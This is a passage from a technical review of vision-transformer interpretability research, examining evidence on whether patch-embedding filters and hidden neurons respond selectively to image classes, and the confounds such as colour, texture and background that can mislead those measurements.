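The same problem affects the pictures Nguyen and colleagues made for later layers. They added up the first-layer products, weighted by each patch's attention to the others, and left out the MLPs. A dog in one of these pictures may again be a copy of the dog in the photograph.

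### What a filter's mean response can reveal

Averaging a filter's output over a whole class works in the same way as averaging it over one picture: apart from a constant, the result is the filter's response to the average patch. Let $x^{n,i}$ be patch $i$ of image $n$, and let class $c$ contain $N_c$ images. For a filter with weights $e$,

$$\bar r_c = \frac{1}{196\,N_c}\sum_{n \in c}\sum_{i=1}^{196} x^{n,i}e = \bar x_c\,e$$

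where $\bar x_c$ is the average of all the patches in the class. The difference between elephants and dogs is then

$$\bar r_{\text{elephant}} - \bar r_{\text{dog}} = (\bar x_{\text{elephant}} - \bar x_{\text{dog}})\,e$$

If two classes have the same average patch, no filter can have different means for them, however different the animals look.

The average patch of a class is also nearly uniform. The grid cuts up each photograph without regard to its contents, so over thousands of patches the top left pixel has about the same average colour as any other. Gradual changes across the photographs leave a slight trace. If brightness falls steadily from 0.9 at the top of every picture to 0.3 at the bottom, the average patch gets darker by only 0.04 from its top row to its bottom row. Ignoring this trace, we get

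$$\bar r_c \approx R_c\,s_R + G_c\,s_G + B_c\,s_B$$

Here $R_c$, $G_c$ and $B_c$ are the average red, green and blue values in photographs of the class, and $s_R$, $s_G$ and $s_B$ are the sums of the filter's weights for each colour.

If a filter's weights summed to −10 for red, 0 for green and 10 for blue, its mean response to a class would be ten times the difference between the class's average blue and average red values.

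| Class | Average red | Average blue | Mean response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Elephants | 0.47 | 0.45 | −0.2 |
| Cats | 0.51 | 0.42 | −0.9 |
| Dogs | 0.50 | 0.40 | −1.0 |

This filter ranks fish and elephants above cats and dogs, just as filter 714 supposedly does. Any filter whose weights have the same three sums would do the same. The ranking arises because the filter responds more strongly to blue than to red, yet it would hold up on new photographs and with shuffled labels as a control.

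Under this formula, every filter's list of class means is a mixture of the same three lists, the average red, green and blue of each class, so by this measure the 768 filters can specialise in different classes only by colour. Averaging the responses separately at each of the 196 positions gives slightly more information, because each result then depends on the average patch at that position. These averages can reflect a coarse layout, such as blue at the top of the picture and brown at the bottom.

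For filters that respond to edges, the mean is about the same for every class, because their positive and negative weights roughly cancel within each colour.

### What squared responses add

Edges have an effect if we square each output before averaging. The mean square of a filter's output (again without constants) is

$$\frac{1}{196\,N_c}\sum_{n \in c}\sum_{i=1}^{196} (x^{n,i}e)^2 = e^{\top} S_c\, e$$

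$S_c$ is a 768×768 table that holds the average product of the two pixel values for each pair of positions in the patch, so it describes how pixels vary together. In a class with many vertical stripes, for instance, pixels in the same column tend to have similar values. The mean square therefore depends on how much contrast the photographs contain at the filter's preferred orientation, colour and spatial frequency (how fine the stripes are). Absolute values measure much the same thing but are less affected by a few extreme patches.

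A filter for vertical stripes might output 3 or −3 on a zebra, depending on whether a white or a black stripe falls on its positive weights, and 0.5 or −0.5 on an elephant's flank. If both signs are equally common, the mean output is 0 for both animals, but the mean square is 9 for the zebra and 0.25 for the elephant. By mean square, the filter prefers zebras, though it would respond just as strongly to a picket fence. The mean square also depends on lighting, since doubling a photograph's contrast multiplies it by four.

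The mean square still doesn't measure how the stripes combine into an animal. If two classes have the same table $S_c$, every filter has the same mean square for both, even if one class shows zebras and the other scrambled pieces of zebra.

If a filter were a template for something small enough to fit in a patch, such as an eye, its highest output over the patches of a picture would be a better measure than either average. But a linear filter is a poor detector even of its own template, because its output is the product of the patch's strength, the filter's strength and how well the two match. If the filter has strength 1, a patch with strength 5 that matches it almost perfectly (0.9) gives an output of 4.5, while a patch with strength 20 that matches it poorly (0.3) gives 6. The filter has no threshold that would exclude the second patch.

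In ViT-B/16, 768 filters act on the 768 pixel values of each patch, so the first layer is a square linear map. If no filter is a linear combination of the others, we can reverse the map and recover the patch exactly from its embedding, so the layer neither adds nor removes information. A linear classifier that works on these embeddings would therefore work equally well on the raw pixels, although Nguyen and colleagues wrote that the first-layer embeddings "already carry rich semantic details". The Large model has 1,024 filters for the same 768 values, so at least 256 of them are redundant.

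### Early units and simple features

Research on early layers has found responses to simple features such as orientation and colour, but little of it concerns individual patch-embedding filters. The quality of the evidence also varies considerably.

Karim and Wildes (2023), in *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*, compared the first-layer filters of a ViT with those of AlexNet. They saw oriented patterns in both, but the ViT's patterns were more complicated and covered more of the filter's area. For the ViT, they examined the first 28 principal components of the filters. These are blends that capture as much of the variation among the filters as possible, so an individual filter may not look like any of them. The patterns also depend on training. Nordström et al. (2025), in *Quick ViTs*, report that the filters of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, look qualitatively different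 from those of DeiT III, a model trained to classify images, so a finding about filter 714 in one model is not evidence about filter 714 in another.

The filters' combined output provides evidence about colour. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) averaged the tokens at each depth of eleven image encoders and tested how closely the colour structure in each layer matched that of human vision. In models trained on image captions, the match was already high at the input embedding, before the first block. We would expect this if averaging the filter outputs over all patches leaves mainly the average colour.

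Somewhat more specific features appear after the first block. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a token vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and labelled 6,600 of these features by hand across a ViT trained on labels, CLIP and DINOv2. The features in early layers were mostly for colours, lines and other local patterns. One responded to L-shaped corners, but not when the corner was split between patches. The second layer of the label-trained ViT had features for curves, each tuned to a particular angle, which together covered all angles. In a blind comparison, volunteers rated the autoencoder features, which are directions in the space of token vectors, as easier to interpret than single units.

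#### Orientation in eight families of models

*IRIS*, from August 2026, has the most systematic measurements of orientation. It showed vision transformers 720 images for each patch size, all striped patterns that fade out towards the edges, with 36 orientations, five spatial frequencies and four phases (positions of the light and dark bands). It recorded responses at nine depths in models from eight families, covering five kinds of training. The units measured were residual-stream coordinates, hidden neurons and sparse-autoencoder features.

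For each unit they averaged the responses over patches and combined the four phases by taking the root mean square. They then subtracted the lowest value from the resulting curve and computed an orientation selectivity index:

$$\text{OSI} = \frac{\left|\sum_k \tilde r(\theta_k)\,e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k \tilde r(\theta_k)}$$

Here $\tilde r(\theta_k)$ is the response that remains at orientation $\theta_k$. The index is 1 if the unit responds to only one orientation and close to 0 if it responds about equally to all of them. A unit counted as selective if its index was higher than almost all the values obtained by shuffling the orientations (p < 0.05).

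In most models, the early layers had the largest share of orientation-selective units. Their tuning was often about as sharp as in the primary visual cortex, with the response above baseline falling by half within 15° to 40° of the preferred orientation. The researchers also scored each layer as a whole on whether gratings with similar orientations produced similar responses. In most models this score rose and then fell, but the depth at which it fell depended on training. It stayed high until about 60% of the way through DINOv2 and DINOv3, but fell sharply after about 10% in AIMv2, which learned by predicting images piece by piece. In MAE, which learned by filling in hidden patches, it was still rising in the last layer.

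After training, the early and middle layers of one large model, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, had more selective hidden neurons than an untrained network of the same design, while the deep layers had lost selectivity. Training therefore strengthens orientation tuning in the earlier part of the network, but some of it is present before training.

The share of selective units may overstate how strongly the units' responses depend on orientation. Because the index subtracts the lowest response first, a unit whose response varies smoothly between 10.0 and 10.1 gets the same score, 0.5, as a unit whose response varies between 0 and 10. Shuffling would rarely produce such a high score for either unit, so both count as selective.

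*IRIS* also doesn't test filters 714 and 732 directly, because its shallowest recordings come from the first transformer block, one step after the filters. Its procedure wouldn't suit them either, because it averages over patches before squaring. Most of a linear filter's response to a striped pattern would cancel out in that average, so the squaring has to come first.

#### Errors in judging the angle of a line

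Bahador (2025), in *Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases*, also claims to find selectivity for orientation and colour, but from different evidence. She fine-tuned a ViT-Base model to estimate properties of a single line on a noisy black background. Four datasets of 50,000 images each varied the line's angle, then added variation in length, width and colour one at a time. The model's angle estimates had the lowest error at 180°, a horizontal line. By colour, the average error was highest for blue lines (38.1°) and lowest for orange ones (27.0°). Bahador compares these results to the human visual system, which is more sensitive to horizontal and vertical lines than to slanted ones.

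These are errors in the model's final answers, so they don't show how any unit responds. The low error at 180° may also come from the way she coded the angles. She rescaled them so that 0° became −1, 180° became 0 and angles just below 360° came close to +1. A model that outputs values near the middle of this range when it can't determine the angle will have a low error at 180°. A plain line looks the same at 0° and 180°, so a true advantage for horizontal lines should appear at both angles.

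The line's two ends could also explain the size of the errors. For blue lines the median error was only 7.2° but the mean was 38.1°, so a minority of the errors must have been very large. This would happen if the model sometimes mistook the end of a line for its start, which changes the angle by 180°. White lines had a lower mean error, 28.9°. Blue lines may be harder to see in the noise, because pure blue differs from the black background in only one of the three colour channels, while white differs in all three.

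### A class-by-class test

To settle the claim about filters 714 and 732, a researcher would need the same pretrained model and photographs that nobody used to choose the filters. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of its three elephant labels, so the researcher could compare 150 images of elephants with 150 each of fish, dogs and cats. Nguyen and colleagues number the filters from 1 in their equations, but most software counts from 0, so the researcher should check which filter "714" refers to.

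For each photograph and each of the two filters, the researcher would compute the mean, root mean square and highest output over the patches. The lowest output should count as well, because a filter and its negative are equally useful to the model. The AUC measures how well each number separates elephants and fish from dogs and cats. The claim holds only if filter 714 favours elephants and fish and filter 732 favours dogs and cats. With 300 images in each group, the AUC of a filter with no preference would lie between about 0.45 and 0.55 in 95% of cases.

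If a preference does appear, the next step is to find its source by changing the photographs or the filter and measuring again.

| Change | What stays the same | If the preference remains |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the photographs to greyscale | shapes and brightness | it doesn't depend on colour |
| Replace each photograph with its average colour | average colour only | colour alone is enough |
| Split each photograph into waves and shift them at random | average colour, and contrast at each orientation and spatial frequency | it doesn't depend on shape |
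| Scramble the filter's own pattern in the same way | the filter's overall tuning to colour, orientation and spatial frequency | the exact pattern of the filter doesn't matter |
| Replace the filter with random blends of all 768 | the space of token vectors | filter 714 isn't special |

*Planckian Jitter* (2022) uses a convenient index for the greyscale comparison, which is 1 minus the ratio of a unit's total response for greyscale images to its total response for the colour versions. The paper counts units above 0.25 as highly colour-selective and units below 0.1 as practically colour-blind. For patch-embedding filters, the researcher should compute the index from absolute outputs.

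Some of these results are predictable. A preference in the mean output must remain when each photograph is reduced to its average colour, apart from the small effect of gradual changes across the picture. A preference in the root mean square should mostly remain when the photographs are scrambled, because scrambling barely changes the table $S_c$. Only the highest and lowest outputs could show a preference for a particular shape. A filter receives one patch at a time, so this would usually be the shape of a part, such as an eye or the edge of a fin.

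Testing the broader claim, that different filters specialise in different kinds of object, requires all 768 filters and all 1,000 classes. The researcher would measure every filter's response to every class on half of the images, predict these responses from each class's average colour and its contrast at different orientations and spatial frequencies, and subtract the predictions. If sets of filters still favoured the same sets of classes, and the same pattern appeared in the other half of the images, Nguyen and colleagues would be right that the filters specialise in kinds of object. Otherwise, the filters' preferences among animals would be by-products of their preferences for colours and textures.

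## Do neurons in later layers respond to particular classes?

Unlike a patch-embedding filter, a hidden neuron can receive information from the whole image, so it could respond to elephants and not just to patches of grey. Researchers have found that for some neurons in later layers, the images that activate them most all show one kind of object, while neurons in early layers mostly respond to colours and textures. But most of this evidence covers only the images that activate a neuron most, and doesn't show how it responds to other images.

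### Pictures made for a single neuron

In 2022, Ghiasi and colleagues constructed a new image for each hidden neuron they studied. Their procedure starts from random noise $x$ and adds up the neuron's values $h_p$ over all patches:

$$L(x) = \sum_p h_p(x)$$

It then computes how $L$ changes with each pixel, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises $L$, and repeats this for 400 steps.

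On its own, this tends to produce fine-grained noise that excites the neuron but looks like nothing to a person. To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, called total variation (TV). They also used eight altered copies of the image at every step, each shifted by up to 32 pixels, recoloured at random and overlaid with noise:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \sum_{k=1}^{8} L(T_k(x)) - \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

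Here $T_k$ is the alteration that makes copy $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A pattern that works only at exact pixel positions raises $L$ in few of the copies, so the procedure favours patterns that excite the neuron wherever they appear. The researchers put each finished image next to the ImageNet photographs that excited the neuron most and a map of the patches where it was active.

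This worked for hidden neurons but not for keys, queries and values, whose images looked much alike in early and deep layers. Ghiasi and colleagues attribute this to crowding, but the choice of axes could also explain it. Attention compares queries and keys only through their dot products, and rotating both in the same way leaves every dot product unchanged. A single coordinate of a query is therefore as arbitrary as a single coordinate of a token, and may not correspond to anything coherent that an image could show.

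In ViT-B/32, a version of the model with larger patches, the images for hidden neurons showed edges and textures in early layers, parts of objects in middle layers, and whole objects in deep layers. Convolutional networks show the same progression, which their design encourages because early units receive only a small area of the picture. A vision transformer has no such limit after its first attention step, so the order must come from training or from the number of steps it takes to compute something complex.

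One hidden neuron in the last layer of ViT-B/16 responded most strongly to shopping carts. "Shopping cart" is an ImageNet class, so this neuron is some evidence of class selectivity. Its value was nearly the same at every patch, including patches that showed no part of a cart, which suggests that it responded to the picture as a whole. But it is one example out of 36,864 hidden neurons, and Ghiasi and colleagues don't report what share of neurons produced a recognisable object, or how strongly the shopping-cart neuron responded to other classes. The photograph that activates a neuron most strongly can also mislead, as with the layer 5 neuron that responded to gravel and not to the lizard on it.

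#### Neurons for abstract themes

CLIP is a model trained to match images with their captions. In its vision transformer, Ghiasi and colleagues found hidden neurons that seemed to respond to themes instead of objects. The image they constructed for one neuron in layer 10 resembled skulls and tombstones, and the photographs that activated it most included bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. For another neuron in the same layer, the constructed image looked like a disco ball, and the photographs showed loudspeakers, boomboxes, a record player and a performer. The researchers interpreted these two as neurons for morbidity and music. Other neurons seemed to respond to views from above, or to pairs of pictures side by side, as in "before and after". The researchers didn't find such neurons in models trained only to classify images.

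A caption can mention a mood, a viewpoint or an activity, while an ImageNet label only names a thing, so it makes sense that CLIP would develop neurons of this kind. The evidence again consists of selected examples, and for the two themes the researchers show seven of the ten strongest photographs. A constructed image can mislead without such photographs. For one CLIP neuron, the constructed image showed a crowd of people, which suggests a neuron for people, but the photographs that activated it most showed many copies of the same object, whatever the object was.

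A theme neuron responds to several classes, but with 1,000 classes in the dataset the class selectivity index would hardly penalise it.

### Labelling whole layers with words

Dorszewski and colleagues replaced chosen examples with a survey of every block. They examined four vision transformers with the same architecture, each with 768 output channels in each of 12 blocks, and gave each channel the English word that best described its strongest images. They used CLIP-Dissect, an automatic method by Oikarinen and Weng, which works as follows:

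1. Collect a set of probe images and a list of words. Dorszewski and colleagues used 113,305 images, made up of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and 63,305 from another dataset, Broden, together with the 20,000 most common words in English.
2. Use CLIP to turn every image and every word into a vector, and take the dot product of each image with each word. The result is a table of about 2.3 billion numbers that measure how well each word fits each image.
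3. Run the images through the model under study and record the response of each channel.
4. Find the images that excite the channel most, score every word by how well it fits them, and choose the word with the highest score.

The score for a word $c$ is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{D} \log\bigl[1 + w_D\,(p(c \mid D) - 1)\bigr] - \lambda \log p(c)$$

The sum runs over all the probe images. $p(c \mid D)$ is CLIP's estimate, as a probability, of how well the word fits image $D$. The weight $w_D$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which $D$ belongs to the channel's strongest images. An image that clearly belongs ($w_D = 1$) contributes $\log p(c \mid D)$, so a word that fits it badly gets a much lower score, while one that clearly doesn't ($w_D = 0$) contributes $\log 1 = 0$. The last term favours specific words. "Animal" may fit a channel's strongest images slightly better than "elephant", but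 it also fits many other images, so "elephant" can still score higher.

CLIP-Dissect always returns a word, even for a channel where the images that activate it most strongly have nothing in common. In a user study by Oikarinen and Weng, about 55–80% of the words fitted their units, and 20–30% of units had no simple description. Dorszewski and colleagues therefore kept only the channels that scored above their layer's mean. They sorted the remaining 1,450 different words into nine categories, such as colours, objects and machines, and natural elements and organisms. Two chatbots did most of the sorting, and the researchers checked and adjusted it.

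#### From green to elephants

Colours were the largest category in the first block of all four models. In the model trained on labelled photographs, the word "green" described 19 channels. Colours became rarer with depth and had almost disappeared by the last block. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle blocks, and objects and organisms dominated the late ones. "Elephant" is among the words that passed the cut-off, so at least one channel in these models responded most strongly to images that CLIP matched with elephants.

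The number of different words also rose, from fewer than 100 in early blocks to about twice as many in late blocks, although roughly the same number of channels kept their labels. Each word in the first block therefore described more than three channels on average, while most words in late blocks described only one or two. The researchers also used a network trained on human ratings to estimate the visual complexity of the five images that activated each channel most strongly. Average complexity rose steadily with depth in three of the models. In DINOv2 it peaked in the middle blocks, fell a little and rose again at the end.

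How a model had learned made a difference, mainly in the middle and late blocks:

| Model | What it learned from | What set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | labelled photographs | most different words; very many organisms in late blocks |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images without labels | highest scores; places and activities most common in middle blocks; sharp rise in objects in the last block |
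| CLIP | images with captions | most objects and machines in most blocks; about a quarter of labelled channels in late blocks describe activities |
| MAE | images with hidden patches to fill in | fewest different words; almost half the labelled channels in middle blocks describe textures and materials |

These differences fit what each model was trained to do. Captions, which CLIP learns from, often mention what people are doing, and MAE needs to continue textures to fill in missing patches. DINOv2's channels had the highest mean score, 0.21, compared with 0.17 for CLIP, MAE and the supervised ViT. We might have expected CLIP's channels to score highest, because CLIP also measured how well the words fit the images.

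Dorszewski and colleagues ran the same analysis on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Its layers also progressed from colours to textures to objects, and its middle layers had more textures than those of the transformers. This agrees with the progression Ghiasi and colleagues saw, although they studied hidden neurons with a different method.

#### After training on birds and blood cells

The researchers then trained three of the transformers further on two narrower tasks, distinguishing 200 bird species and distinguishing eight types of blood cell under a microscope. Afterwards, the late blocks had fewer different words. In the blood-cell models, colours and textures became more common, while organisms, objects and activities became rarer. In the bird models, colours became more common, but the category that includes birds grew only slightly on average, with most of the growth in CLIP. DINOv2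 barely changed and still classified the birds best (87% correct, against 80% for CLIP), perhaps because it could already distinguish birds well.

Dorszewski and colleagues interpret the falling number of words as a sign that the models forgot concepts that were no longer useful. But the method could also find fewer words if the channels became more specific. Suppose ten channels each came to respond most strongly to a different species of warbler. Most species names aren't among the 20,000 most common English words, so all ten channels might get the label "bird" and count as one concept. The probe images are also a problem for the blood-cell models, because the paper describes only one set, made up of photographs and textures, with no collection of blood cells. A channel that responds to one type of blood cell would get its label from whichever of these images looked most like that cell,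 and the label might well be "purple" or "dotted".

### How much the labels can show

The survey gives good evidence that the inputs that most strongly activate output channels change with depth, but much weaker evidence about how many channels are selective.

The cut-off largely fixes the number of labelled channels in advance. If a layer's scores spread evenly around the mean, half its channels pass. The four transformers averaged between 309 and 331 labelled channels out of 768 (40–43%), which is less than half because a few very high scores pull the mean up. A layer full of clear preferences and a layer with hardly any could both have 41% of their channels labelled. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their cut-off can hide differences between layers and models. They chose it to make the categories comparable, and they report that a fixed cut-off leaves the trends in categories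 unchanged.

The number of different words rises partly because the vocabulary has fewer words for colours than for natural things or objects. Of the words that passed, only 45 name colours, while 254 name natural things and 449 name objects and machines. The 19 "green" channels might respond to 19 different shades or arrangements of green that everyday English has no separate words for.

There was also no comparison with untrained networks. Even random weights pass on colour, so an untrained transformer would probably have "green" channels in its first block too. It seems much less likely to have channels for violins or mushrooms in its last block, but without the comparison we can't tell how many of the late labels depend on training.

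#### A matching word doesn't exclude other classes

The score uses only the images that a channel responds to most strongly. A channel could respond to every bus half as strongly as it responds to elephants and still get the label "elephant", with the same score as if it didn't respond to buses at all. So the label doesn't show that the channel responds to little else, and it isn't based on a comparison of the channel's mean responses to each class.

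Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, tested how well such labels predict a unit's responses to new images. They had an image generator produce pictures of each label and checked whether the unit responded more strongly to them than to a set of other images. For 100 units at the end of each network, the average AUC of CLIP-Dissect's labels was 0.90 for ResNet-18 and 0.87 for ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet. For ViT-B/16 it was only 0.74, and for the newer DINOv3 it was 0.76. (They tested units without a cut-off, so the labels that Dorszewski and colleagues kept may do better.)

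These channels may respond to something specific despite the low figures. Zaigrajew and colleagues also built a method that searches for a better label for each unit. A language model proposes a description, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average response to them is the description's score. The language model then uses the best descriptions so far to propose another, for ten rounds. The labels from this search reached an AUC of 0.94 on both transformers. Across all the networks, a quarter of the winning labels were new descriptions rather than ImageNet class names from the start of the search.

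Some of this advantage comes from the test itself, because the same image generator supplied the pictures for the search and for the test. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore added a test on real photographs, which measured the correlation between a unit's response and how well its label fitted each photograph according to another image–text model. Their labels again did better than CLIP-Dissect's, but the average correlation for ViT-B/16 was only 0.026, against 0.007, which means that the label accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in a unit's responses. This figure makes the labels look worse than they are, because labels for rare things can't reach high correlations and the second model's scores add noise. But it does show that a label can describe the images a unit responds to most strongly and still explain little of its behaviour across all images.

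One late channel of ViT-B/16 responds about equally to killer whales and figs. The search chose the label "killer whale" for it, while CLIP-Dissect chose "figs". Both labels passed the test with generated pictures, with AUCs of 0.95 and 1.00. "Fig" was also the second-best label in the search, with an average response of 0.91 against 0.93 for "killer whale". Either label alone would make the channel look class-selective.

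#### Whether an output channel is the right thing to label

Each output channel mixes all the hidden neurons in its block. If one hidden neuron responds to killer whales and another to figs, and both have large positive weights for the same channel, the channel will respond to both. Several weakly selective hidden neurons can also combine to make a channel clearly selective. We therefore can't infer how many hidden neurons are selective from the number of labelled channels.

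The brain-scan experiment by Robinson and Bonner bears on whether the axes of these channels have any meaning. The MLP adds its 768 outputs to the 768 coordinates of the token one by one, so output channel 5 feeds coordinate 5 of the layer's output, which is what they studied. Besides random rotations, they tried rotating the coordinates onto their principal components, the axes along which the responses vary most. They then scored each network by

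$$\frac{\text{original axes} - \text{random axes}}{\text{principal components} - \text{random axes}}$$

where each term stands for how well the scans could be predicted across different numbers of coordinates. A score of 0 means that the original axes are no better than random ones, and 1 means that they are as good as the principal components. In some vision transformers, the original axes matched the principal components.

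Labeling single channels in models like CLIP and DINOv2 is reasonable, since the scores were higher for models trained on captions or without labels. The case is weaker for the supervised ViT, although that model had the largest number of different words. But Robinson and Bonner didn't measure responses to image classes, so their result isn't conclusive. A direct test would run CLIP-Dissect on random rotations of a block's channels. If these scored as high as the original channels, the labels would describe the block as a whole rather than its individual channels.

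### Class information beyond single units

A layer can contain a clear signal for a class even if no single unit does. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* used sparse-autoencoder features to trace how a ViT-B/16 recognised a picture of a Granny Smith apple. In layers 0 to 5, the most important features responded to green. Features for round shapes appeared in layer 6 and for round fruit in layer 8. A feature that responded only to Granny Smiths appeared in layer 9 and remained the most important one up to the classification.

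The paper also compared pictures by their 100 most important features in each layer. In later layers, two pictures of the same class shared more and more of these features, while pictures of different classes still shared few. This pattern appeared in the supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP. It supports the view that later layers represent classes more explicitly, but it concerns features rather than the model's own units.

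The paper's blind ratings are more relevant to single units. They covered 640 features and units in each layer, and both the researchers and the volunteers found single units harder to interpret than features at every depth. Interpretability was also lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. Some middle-layer features responded to things that are hard to name, such as the gap between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. A vocabulary of common words would miss these, so low scores in the middle layers don't necessarily mean that the units there lack clear preferences.

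### The missing distribution

A general answer would require the class selectivity of every hidden neuron in every layer. Rafegas and colleagues published such a breakdown for a convolutional network in 2017. By their index, about 5% of the units in the third convolutional layer were quite class-selective, and most of the class-selective units were in deeper layers. As of October 2026, no published study appears to give a comparable distribution for a vision transformer, though several measure related properties.

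*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* studied the hidden neurons of ViT-B/16 and found that similar classes tended to share their most influential neurons. But the method selects only one neuron per layer for each picture, so it provides no information about the other 3,071 in that layer. It also measures a neuron's influence on the model's answer, not how strongly the neuron responds to each class.

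Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, do report a distribution over all the output channels of a large CLIP model, 1,024 in each of 24 blocks. They first tried ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, but found the responses hard to analyse because the photographs contained so many features. They switched to 500 artificial images of coloured shapes, with five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each channel they took the 30 strongest images, counted how often each of these 16 features appeared, and turned the counts into shares $a_i$ that add up to 1. The selectivity measure was the entropy:

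$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{16} a_i \log a_i$$

Low entropy means that a few features dominate the strongest images. Because every shape also has a colour and a position, the ranking favours channels tuned to combinations of features over channels tuned to one. If each of the strongest images contains a single shape, a channel that responds to circles of any colour in any position has an entropy of about 2.2, not far below the maximum of 2.8, while one that responds only to red circles in the centre has an entropy of 1.1. The distribution also covers shapes and colours, so it can't show how many channels prefer dogs or elephants.

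Other recent work also doesn't show whether neurons in later layers respond to particular classes. *IRIS* interprets the loss of orientation selectivity in deep layers as a shift towards representing meaning, but its striped patterns can't show what deep units respond to instead. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) used a vision-language model to judge whether neurons respond to one visual feature or several, comparing neurons that recur across models with random ones. This doesn't measure whether the neurons prefer a class.

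The missing measurement would take little compute. Ghiasi and colleagues ran ImageNet's validation set through their models in under 20 minutes on one graphics card. Storing the average activation on each image for each of ViT-B/16's 36,864 hidden neurons would take about 7 gigabytes. Those averages would be enough to calculate every neuron's mean activation and AUC for every class. Repeating the run on untrained networks would give the chance level for each layer.

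## Is a selective neuron responding to the class, or to something that comes with it?

Ghiasi and colleagues found a layer 5 neuron that was active on the gravel in a photograph but not on the lizard. Someone comparing the neuron's mean activation across classes could easily mistake it for a lizard neuron, because the means don't show which part of a photograph it responds to.

Suppose the neuron's average over patches is 1.0 for photographs that contain gravel and 0.1 for photographs that don't, whatever else they show. Suppose also that 60% of lizard photographs contain gravel, but only 10% of other photographs do. The class means are then

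$$\mu_{\text{lizard}} = 0.6 \times 1.0 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.64, \qquad \mu_{\text{rest}} = 0.1 \times 1.0 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$$

This gives a class selectivity index of 0.54 and an AUC of 0.75 for lizards. Both would hold up on new photographs and beat shuffled labels, because the neuron really does respond more to photographs of lizards. Those checks protect against chance, but here the problem is that lizards and gravel are confounded: they appear together so often that a response to one looks like a response to the other. The difference between the means is a product of two factors:

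$$\mu_{\text{lizard}} - \mu_{\text{rest}} = (0.6 - 0.1) \times (1.0 - 0.1) = 0.45$$

The first factor is how much more often gravel appears with lizards, and the second is how much gravel raises the neuron's response. The lizard itself contributes nothing, so if we compared only photographs with gravel, the neuron would respond equally to lizards and to everything else. But someone would first have to mark which photographs contain gravel, because ImageNet has no label for it.

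### Separating the object from what surrounds it

Gravel is only one of many things that can come with a class.

| What comes with the class | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Background | camels and sand | map the response by patch, black out the camel, or paste it onto another background |
| Colour | flamingos and pink | convert the photograph to greyscale or recolour the bird |
| Texture | leopards and spots | blur the photograph, or show spotted fabric |
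| Other objects | fish and the hands that hold them | black out the fish and the hands separately |
| Photographic style | insects and close-ups | compare close-ups of insects with close-ups of flowers |

Mapping a neuron's response patch by patch is the quickest of these tests, but it doesn't work in the last layer, where a neuron tends to have nearly the same value in every patch. In earlier layers the map can be misleading because attention mixes information between patches, so a neuron could be active on gravel only because there is a lizard nearby. Ghiasi and colleagues have some evidence that a patch's activity in these layers depends mostly on what that patch shows. They took the photographs that most strongly activated each neuron, blacked out the inactive patches, and then blacked out a growing share of the active ones. In every layer but the last, the remaining activity fell roughly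 in proportion to the share they removed.

Blacking out the object is a test that works in any layer. Ghiasi and colleagues used it to measure how much whole models rely on backgrounds. Some of ImageNet's training photographs come with bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn around the objects. They blacked out either the inside or the outside of the boxes for the labelled class, and counted how often the correct class was among the model's five highest scores. The last two columns give the accuracy on these blacked-out photographs as a percentage of each model's accuracy on full photographs.

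| Model | Full photograph (%) | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 99.6 | 96.2 | 33.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.2 | 95.6 | 31.6 |
| ViT-L/32 | 99.3 | 93.9 | 31.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | 98.4 | 93.9 | 28.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 98.9 | 90.7 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0 | 89.7 | 18.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 96.6 | 89.6 | 17.5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 96.1 | 86.8 | 15.9 |

Five random guesses would include the correct class only 0.5% of the time, so all eight models get a lot of information from the background. The four vision transformers get more from it than the four convolutional networks, but their performance also drops less when the background is missing.

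These figures need careful interpretation. A box around a wolf also contains some of the grass and snow at its feet, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge, so the "object only" pictures still show some background. In the "background only" pictures, the black rectangle still shows the object's size and proportions, and any objects of other classes remain visible. The model may also have memorized some of the backgrounds, since these are training photographs.

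The results are about the models' answers, not single neurons, but they make it likely that some neurons respond to backgrounds. Ghiasi and colleagues show a neuron in layer 6 that seems to respond to grass and snow together. The photograph that activates it most shows a wolf, but the neuron is active only on the background.

To apply the same test to a single neuron, a researcher would record its response to each photograph before and after blacking out the object. A black rectangle can change a neuron's response no matter what it covers, so the researcher should also black out an equal area of background and compare the two effects.

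Swapping backgrounds gives a clearer answer because it varies the object and the background independently. Suppose a neuron is tested on a lizard on gravel, a lizard on a leaf, a bird on gravel and a bird on a leaf. A lizard neuron should respond to both lizards, and a gravel neuron to both pictures with gravel. A neuron that needs the combination should respond only to the lizard on gravel. In ordinary photographs, all three neurons could have a higher mean response to lizards. Cutting out an animal leaves unnatural edges, so the researcher should also paste the lizard back onto gravel to check that the editing doesn't change the response.

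Blurring is a better test for texture in vision transformers than in convolutional networks. When Ghiasi and colleagues filtered the fine detail out of ImageNet photographs, ResNet accuracy fell sharply, while ViTs were much less affected. If a ViT neuron stops responding to blurred leopards that the model can still recognise, the neuron probably depends on the fine texture of the fur.

Style is hard to edit, so matched pairs are more practical. If a neuron responds as strongly to close-ups of flowers as to close-ups of insects, it isn't selective for insects. The pairs should also match in lighting, framing and background, since any other difference between them could explain a difference in response.

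### Why the strongest images mislead

Many claims about what a unit responds to are based on the ten or so images that activate it most. In a dataset of 50,000 images, ten are 0.02% of the total, all from the top of the unit's activation range. Images that activate the unit less strongly may not share what these ten have in common.

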